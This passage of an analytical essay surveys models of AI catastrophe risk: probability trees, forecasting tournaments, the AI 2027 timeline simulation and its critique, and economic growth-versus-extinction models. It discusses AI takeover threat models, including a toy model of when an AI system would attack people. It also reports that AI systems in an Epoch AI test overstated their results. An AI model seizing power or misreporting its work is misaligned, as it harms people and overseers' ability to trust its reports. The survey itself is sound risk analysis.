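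The shift does matter for some problems. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same arithmetic to ask why astronomers have found no alien civilizations. They wanted the probability that the number of other civilizations in the galaxy is below one. Wide uncertainty in the factors raises that probability because it makes very low numbers much more likely. Someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs the mean risk, which doesn't fall in this way.

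Bates's second analysis changed the structure. He complained that people working on AI risk had developed many ways to estimate parameters, such as surveys and prediction markets, but that he could find only one fully specified published structure, Carlsmith's. That structure covers whether every step toward catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't model timing, so it leaves out the possibility that something else happens first.

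He therefore gave each step a duration as well as a probability, and ran thousands of simulations. Each simulation ended with whichever came first: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic. With inputs from his survey, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

A simpler model of whether a solution arrives before a takeover gives a similar reduction. If a takeover would come between 10 and 30 years from now and a solution between 10 and 50, with every date in each range equally likely, the solution comes first a quarter of the time. This lowers a takeover risk of 8 percent to 6 percent.

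Bates is right that timing belongs in the model. His result is less secure, because he assumed that the solution arrives all at once and reduces the risk to zero, which would require every developer to adopt it. He may also have counted some progress twice, since Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise already allows for fifty years of alignment research, and the people in Bates's survey may have allowed for it too. Most importantly, he chose to add ways for an AI catastrophe to be avoided or preempted, whereas adding further routes to one would have produced a higher estimate. The analysis shows that a model's structure can change the estimated risk by a third, but it gives little reason to think that a better structure would lower it.

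### Forecasters who argued without agreeing

If people disagree because they have never compared their reasoning step by step, structured discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a large attempt at this, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. Participants largely failed to persuade each other, but the tournament may have been a weak test of structured discussion. One participant later wrote that his group hardly argued and that people put less effort into their estimates than press coverage suggested.

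The Forecasting Research Institute's later project with 22 participants was a stricter test, because the institute selected people who disagreed and gave them time to explore their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far toward the other. The institute found that they disagreed less about longer-term outcomes, so part of the dispute is about speed.

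The two groups also expected to learn from different evidence. The concerned participants said they would learn most from progress or failure in alignment research, while the skeptics said they would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from the near-term economic effects of AI, which dominate public discussion.

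Carlsmith's tree helps to show where he and the superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment disagree. They gave his first three premises a joint probability of 42 percent, twice his own, but gave the last three a joint probability of 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his. They found it fairly likely that people will be able to build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to build, but very unlikely that a catastrophe would then follow. Part of the gap is ethical. They gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and forecasting skill helps little with that question. Carlsmith said the exercise changed his view only somewhat, because he found few of the written arguments persuasive.

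Decomposition can find a disagreement of this kind without settling it. The institute has since tried to identify earlier events that would change people's minds. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports results that Tegan McCaslin and her colleagues published in 2024. The experts they consulted initially put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 17 percent, and the chance of a clear warning by 2050 that AI systems seek power at 54 percent. The warning would raise their extinction estimate to about 23 percent, and its absence would lower it to about 10.5 percent. The most informative of the three events in that example would not quite double the estimate. The concerned and skeptical groups in the earlier debate differed by a factor of more than 160, so they would need to observe several such events and interpret them in the same way before they agreed.

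### "P(doom)" in 2026

People discussing AI risk in public now mostly quote the total probability, called "p(doom)", without the premises behind it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026 after researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity, gives a typical list. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99 percent. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10 and 25. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and skeptic, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

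Several of these figures look similar but may not describe the same event. Axios notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. The older estimates that AI Impacts collected differ even more in what they measure. Toby Ord's 10 percent is the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Paul Christiano's 10 percent is how much worse he expects the future to be because people fail to align AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2 percent is the chance that the current race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. Averaging such numbers would be meaningless, but a reader who saw only the percentages would not know that.

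A bare total, such as Musk's 20 percent, is also hard to update because it doesn't list premises that can be revised separately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that AI models are becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". Someone who now regards Carlsmith's first two premises as settled can set both to 100 percent, and his other four numbers then give 9.9 percent. That person should probably also raise Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise, since it relied on there being decades left to make progress.

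## The AI 2027 forecast and its timeline model

Carlsmith had to guess how likely it is that people will be able to build dangerous AI systems by 2070. Other researchers have tried to calculate when this will happen. The best-known calculation accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI systems could take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. It has one ending in which the AI systems kill everyone and another in which developers slow down and things go better.

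The story came with several research supplements, including a simulation that estimates when AI systems will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. The simulation isn't a risk model, because only the story describes the harm. But the date matters for any risk estimate, since Carlsmith's optimism relied on decades of further safety research.

### Biological anchors and the takeoff model

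In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. No such system existed to measure, so she used biology as a guide. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ by age 30, which might be enough to train a machine that learns as efficiently as a child. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra divided her probability among six such "biological anchors". She then projected chip prices, progress in algorithms and budgets to estimate when a developer could afford each amount of computation. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

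Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. In his takeoff model, AI gradually takes over tasks, including AI research, which speeds up further progress, and rising output pays for more chips. GATE, a later economic model, has a similar loop. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to all of it. The AI 2027 forecasters borrowed many of his modeling choices but believe that some of his key parameters were far off. According to their December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting these parameters moves his median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

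### How the simulation works

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". They define this as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extends a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, then measured each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate. In early 2025, the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since 2024. The method uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to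 9 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose a long horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and come with clearer feedback.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45 percent chance that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and a 10 percent chance that each takes 10 percent more. The argument for acceleration is that someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month project, whereas moving from a one-day project to a two-day project may require new skills.

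Finally, they accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research. In Lifland's central case, a superhuman coder makes algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, whose growth doesn't speed up, so the overall pace becomes (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75 times the old one. The effect starts small and grows as AI systems approach superhuman coding. A Monte Carlo simulation combines all these uncertain values.

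The second method, which Lifland preferred, starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. It then adds time for everything the test leaves out, such as working in huge codebases or without automatic feedback. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own inputs for this method. The median dates were:

| Forecaster | First method | Second method | Overall judgment |
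|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the overall medians. When the story appeared, the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year. The medians are later because the distributions have long tails, with some chance that a superhuman coder arrives after 2050.

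### A small example

Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, so a horizon of 15 minutes has to double a little over 16 times to reach it. If we ignore the speed-up from AI research, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 73 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) ≈ 37 months

The shape of the curve alone brings the date forward by three years.

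Suppose METR had mismeasured badly and the true starting horizon was one minute. Reaching the goal would then take almost four more doublings. With a constant doubling time, this delays the goal by 18 months. On the accelerating curve, it delays the goal by less than three months, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each one takes only a few weeks.

The sum of the series never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however many terms it has. If the count starts in March 2025, the accelerating curve passes every horizon, including a million years, by December 2028, whatever horizon it starts from.

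### What titotal found

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal made this the main objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A Reddit user had run the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. Even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially, because it also included the speed-up from AI research.

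The METR data had only 11 points, too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves that matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting some data over others, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never.

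Running the model backward exposed a mistake in the code. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, far more than the 3 to 30 percent boost to algorithms that Jurkovic himself attributed to AI tools. The code made the speed-up grow too early. Halfway through one example, algorithms should have been improving 1.87 times as fast as they would without AI, but the code gave 3.06.

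The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI systems would match the best humans, but the simulation never used the result. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. A graph on the AI 2027 website, which Scott Alexander shared as the project's prediction, also didn't come from the simulation, and Lifland agreed that it didn't represent the model.

The forecasters acknowledged the coding error, which had made the median about nine months earlier. They had also improved the model in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, mainly by allowing for diminishing returns to research. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. Titotal and Johnson each received $500.

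But the forecasters defended the accelerating curve, and said they should have given it more than 45 percent. An AI system that is better than people at everything could complete any task a person can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. A curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upward at some point, if such a system is possible. But titotal was right that it doesn't show when the bend begins or that each doubling should be 10 percent shorter, and the example above shows how much the result depends on both.

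Titotal and Lifland also disagreed about whether anyone should act on such a model. Titotal wanted better evidence before people based life decisions on it, and recommended plans that would hold up however AI develops. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid forecasting, since even someone deciding whether to start law school is relying on a prediction of what lawyers will be doing in ten years. He argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defense of building the model, but a weaker defense of presenting it to people who couldn't tell which parts were intuition. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

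### Cowen and peer review

Cowen called the dispute a vindication, writing that he had long argued that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Mowshowitz replies that a detailed public critique of this kind is peer review, and that it had worked.

The record supports Mowshowitz on finding errors. AI 2027 did include a formal model, and titotal could find the coding mistake because the forecasters had published all 300 or so lines of code. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts of the scenario without catching it. Journal referees might have missed it too. The *Nature* study of climate damage passed peer review with faulty data for Uzbekistan. Its published critiques took 16 months to appear, compared with less than three months for AI 2027.

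Cowen's case is stronger on timing. A journal would probably have delayed the publicity until someone outside the project had checked the work. Instead, the check depended on a volunteer having the time and motivation to read the code, and it came after the scenario had already been widely read.

### The story's audience

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with members of the team. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction and argued that it relied on narrative technique instead of forecasting.

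The history of the project mostly supports him. One of the forecasters later explained that they first set the story in 2027 based on a personal median, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. They built most of the simulation afterward. When their estimates shifted to later dates, it was too late to move the story by a year. FutureSearch used the same method with different inputs and explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* why it expected the milestone in the 2030s. The story could show only one date, while anyone relying on the simulation would have seen a range at least wide enough to cover both forecasts.

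Alexander, a popular blogger, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had done some of the writing and publicity but could take no credit for the forecast.

Still, the supplements gave the story a credibility that good prose could not, because they suggested that someone had done the calculations. Lifland has acknowledged that Alexander and others sometimes cited the supplements' length as a reason to take the scenario seriously. The story attracted readers, and some of them, probably including many who never opened the model, took the story more seriously because a model came with it. Correcting the model later moved its median by more than two years, but the plot stayed the same.

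### The revised model and the first half of 2026

In December 2025 the forecasters, who work together as the AI Futures Project, released a new model of when coding will be automated and what will follow. Its first milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was late 2029. By spring 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

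The new model still relied on time horizons, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that these had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagreed strongly about how much the curve accelerates. The small example above illustrates both problems. By then the forecasters gave the most weight to coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

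Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at a factor of 2 and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. He assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. Extrapolating time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging, but the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods.

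The forecasters also graded the story against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August they had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The story's label for early 2026, "coding automation", was a good description, and it had put the best Chinese systems about six months behind, when the gap was about seven. But it had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. It also had the leading American company secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, and the forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard. Forecasters grading their own work have some freedom to choose what to count, although these reported clear misses.

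### November 2026

Three months later they changed their minds. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and examining internal data, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. They guessed that roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI itself.

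Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the forecasters had judged AI's boost to research to be well behind the scenario's schedule. Unless developers deliberately slowed down, all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance before 2029.

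Their own model had not predicted the change. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. They looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But those few simulations come from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong, and nobody knows whether it will predict the next few months any better. The simpler extrapolations in the same update, which mostly range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, are easier to trust.

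The case for a revision also depends on METR's figure, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. When METR included other developers' systems, its estimate was 1.4. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI contributes a factor of only about 1.2. In that case, the forecasters would have had much less reason to revise anything.

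Most other evidence from the autumn also points toward rapid acceleration. In September Anthropic estimated that its AI system Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In November METR analyzed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a newly trained model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The OpenAI analysis covers a different company and uses a different kind of measurement, so it supports METR's finding at Anthropic more than another survey of Anthropic's staff would.

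The exception is research ideas. In October the research group Epoch AI asked two AI systems to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results. AI systems can evidently speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments that people have thought of, but in the AI 2027 story they also have to replace the people who come up with the ideas. This limit may be temporary, since Epoch's test covered a single problem and newer systems that already knew about the method did better, though they did not fully solve it.

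By early December 2026, the story's timing looked more accurate than the corrected model's, which had put the superhuman coder in 2029. The original simulation may have come close to the right date partly by luck, like the climate models of the 1970s whose errors canceled out. But the story puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, so its main prediction is still untested.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her earlier forecast, based on biological anchors, was 2050. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another longtime safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but it also describes many skeptics. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo later that month, still has a median of 2040 for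 full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They agreed that either probability is high enough that governments and the public need a plan.

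## Economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

The AI 2027 forecasters tried to work out when AI systems will take over research. Economists have asked how much richer such systems could make people, and how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for that gain. Their models are close in form to what Cowen asked for, but the economists either leave out the chance of a catastrophe or choose a value for it themselves, rather than calculating it.

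### GATE and its missing damages

Epoch AI describes its model, in *GATE* (2025), as an integrated assessment model of AI automation, borrowing the term from climate economics. It joins three modules in a loop. In the first, spending on chips and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it:

price of effective compute = 1 ÷ (hardware efficiency × software efficiency)

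If hardware and software efficiency both double, the price falls by three-quarters. Better software gets more out of every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only when new chips are bought.

The second module converts effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI systems can do. Larger training runs and more computation per task both increase that share. In one of Epoch's examples, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as making the training run ten times as large. In the third module, AI systems and people use capital and natural resources to produce the world's output. An imaginary planner then chooses how much output to reinvest in AI to maximize consumption over time, with later consumption discounted, and the cycle repeats.

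Tasks that only people can do hold back growth. GATE combines human and AI work in roughly this way:

total labor = (s × Aᵏ + (1 − s) × Hᵏ)^(1/k)

Here s is the share of tasks that AI systems do, A is the work they put into each one, H is the human work on each remaining task, and k measures how easily one task can replace another. Epoch's default for k is −0.65. At that value, if H stays at 1 and A grows without limit, automating half of all tasks multiplies total labor by at most 2.9, while automating 90 percent multiplies it by up to 35.

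The tasks that AI cannot do limited growth less than the modelers expected. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year even when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. The model's default settings give 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. They could not fully explain why investors were spending so much less. Epoch AI presents the model as a guide to qualitative patterns and calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

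GATE's long list of limitations includes missing data, job losses and competition between companies, but not catastrophe. The blog post *On not feeling the AGI* pointed out that the model leaves out "the chance we lose control or all die". Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch, noted that AI developers don't bear the consequences of harms such as losing control of weapons, so slower development might be better for society. Users can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, but in a model where AI does no harm, a cap can only make people worse off. Similarly, the optimal policy in DICE would include no emissions cuts if its damage coefficient were zero.

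### Jones's choice between growth and survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made extinction part of the calculation. In the first model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises the growth rate to g but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run it. Consumption per person is multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To compare the two, Jones uses a standard utility function:

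u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

As with φ in DICE, a higher curvature γ makes an extra dollar worth less to rich people. Death has a utility of zero, so the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

Running the AI for one more year puts lives at risk in exchange for more consumption. Society should stop when

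v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Policymakers' usual figure of $10 million per life implies about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is currently about 6, and Jones sets ū to match.

If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the AI should run until v reaches 10. When γ is 1, v equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and society accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is 1.57. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the accepted risk is 2 percent.

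If δ is 2 percent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below the average American's v of 6, so the average American should not want the AI run at all. But if γ is 2, someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and should still want it run. People who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to run the AI.

Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up". His second model doesn't need them. AI now brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and he solves for the largest risk worth taking:

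| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a curvature of 1.5, as in DICE, the same equations give about 10 percent for the first column.

The values in the last column are low for the higher curvatures because utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify only a one-in-seven risk of extinction if the economy would not otherwise grow. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver half of that gain, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. Replacing 10 percent growth with GATE's 23 percent raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to only 6.1 percent, so most of the argument about explosive growth matters little to someone with this utility function.

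Medical progress matters much more than consumption growth in Jones's model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. When Jones also gives future generations much more weight, the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption and longer lives exceeds 90 percent, because all of those generations would live longer. This result depends on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would reject that ethical assumption, and Jones acknowledges the objection.

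The model also allows only two choices, proceeding with AI now or never. An extension posted online, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause. A coding error disclosed in August 2025 had caused the program to stop at a local optimum. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

On Jones's numbers, a pause can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. With a γ of 2, growth of 10 percent and a one-off risk of 4 percent, which is below the cutoff, waiting a year is still better than going ahead if another year of safety research would bring the risk below 3.9 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, delay would lead to more deaths, and the research would have to bring the risk down to 3.4 percent.

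### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and asks what safety is worth. He starts from COVID, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

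In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, drawing the risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent and varying the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

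The baseline figure in this March 2025 draft fails a simple check in dollars. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. On Jones's assumptions, spending that much lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The spending costs more than three times what the benefit is worth. The error appears to arise because the equation measures the value of a life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which makes the benefit look ten times too large.

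With consistent units, the best spending at a 1 percent risk of extinction is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. A 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and it takes a 10 percent risk to justify the recommended 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still conclude, as he does, that the world should spend far more on safety. But he presented 1 percent as a conservative assumption that would persuade people who distrust such surveys, and the argument no longer works for them.

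Shulman and Thornley take the same general approach in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to guard against catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine a probability tree like Carlsmith's with a welfare calculation like Jones's. Their tree has four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out well aligned later go wrong and cannot be corrected (p₄). Doom can come about in two ways:

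p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent. The second term improves on Jones, who considers only an immediate disaster.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for their four probabilities, so they chose numbers that reproduce totals given by well-known people. To match Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, they assume a 30 percent chance of takeover and get a total of 20 percent. To match Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent, they assume an 80 percent chance of takeover but much better odds of alignment, and get 15 percent. They state that the probabilities they chose are illustrations, not the views of the people concerned. They could instead have drawn on the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers had already given for a similar chain of steps.

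They then ask what extinction risk a planner for all of humanity would accept. In their preferred case, curvature is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but their table and discussion support the larger figure.) The limit rises to 45 percent with a curvature of 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2. Jones's limit at a curvature of 2 is thousands of times higher than theirs, even though he assumes AI brings slower growth.

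Most of the gap comes from how much each model values being alive. Jones matches the figure that American regulators use. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their published results fit a multiple of about 47,000, as if a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, the value of a year of life is then

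2 × (√47,000 − 1) ≈ 430 years of consumption

compared with 6 in Jones's model. If their planner used Jones's value and kept the other settings, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 to about 16 percent. They also found that certain extinction would be acceptable only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, and the same change cuts that to 63 years.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic preferences would avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe, and that the world's underinvestment in safety is "colossal". The first conclusion depends heavily on a normalization that few readers would notice. The second is less sensitive to it because their spending estimates use a curvature of 1, at which the normalization makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption instead of 430.

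### What the invented number does

The small exchange economy written in reply to Cowen has no probability of catastrophe, because it assumes that an attack by the AI system would succeed. In a slightly more realistic version, the attack could fail. Suppose the AI system owns 60 percent of all goods, gets everything if an attack succeeds and loses everything if it fails. If its utility is proportional to what it owns, it attacks when the chance of success is above 60 percent. If its utility is the square root of what it owns, it attacks only when the chance is above 77 percent. The curvature of the AI system's preferences then matters as much as the curvature of people's preferences did for Jones, but the modeler has to get the chance of success from outside economics.

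The exchange economy paper presents that as progress. A skeptic who says AI systems will lack the means to kill people has identified the real disagreement and has a reason to support rules that keep AI systems from gaining those means.

Jones's cutoffs are useful for a similar reason. With a curvature of 2 and no medical benefits, the cutoff is 4.9 percent. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38 percent and Carlsmith's revised estimate is more than 10 percent, so whether to go ahead depends on whose estimate is used. If AI would halve the death rate, the cutoff is 29 percent and both estimates fall below it. The superforecasters and Carlsmith would then do better to argue about whether waiting could make AI safer. Readers can learn this from the model without accepting a particular probability of doom.

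Formal models have also brought economists into the discussion. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published Jones's growth paper in 2024, and Epoch AI thanks both Jones and Cowen for their comments on GATE. Cowen's claim that nobody has produced a model no longer holds, but nobody in this group has modeled how the disaster would happen, which was the more important part of his challenge.

The case against these models is that readers can mistake an invented input for a result. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes Jones's spending paper and presents 1 to 8 percent of GDP as the conclusion of a Stanford economist using standard cost-benefit analysis. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the claimed shortfall is more than a thousandfold.) The method is standard, but the risk of 0 to 2 percent is an assumption, and the recommended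 spending was zero in a third of the simulations. A newspaper column carried by DT Next more carefully described the risk figures Jones had gathered as "estimates, or guesstimates".

This danger is greater for the spending model than for the cutoffs. Someone who reads that 4.9 percent is the highest risk worth taking still has to ask how large the risk is. The recommendation that the world spend 8 percent of GDP on safety already depends on Jones's answer to that question, and readers may not realize this.

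## Estimating the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Jones and the other economists had to assume a probability of an AI disaster, because nobody has records of one. But police forces, government agencies and security companies publish figures on cybercrime, so a modeler can start from data and estimate how much AI increases attacks and losses. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to do this in December 2025.

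AI companies mostly test whether a system has a dangerous ability, and add safeguards if it scores above a set level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ability is only a source of risk, so a test score is an input to a risk model rather than an estimate of the risk. The score doesn't show how many criminals would use the ability, whom they would attack or how much the victims would lose. Without those numbers, a company can't tell how much of the risk its safeguards remove.

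### From a test score to a dollar figure

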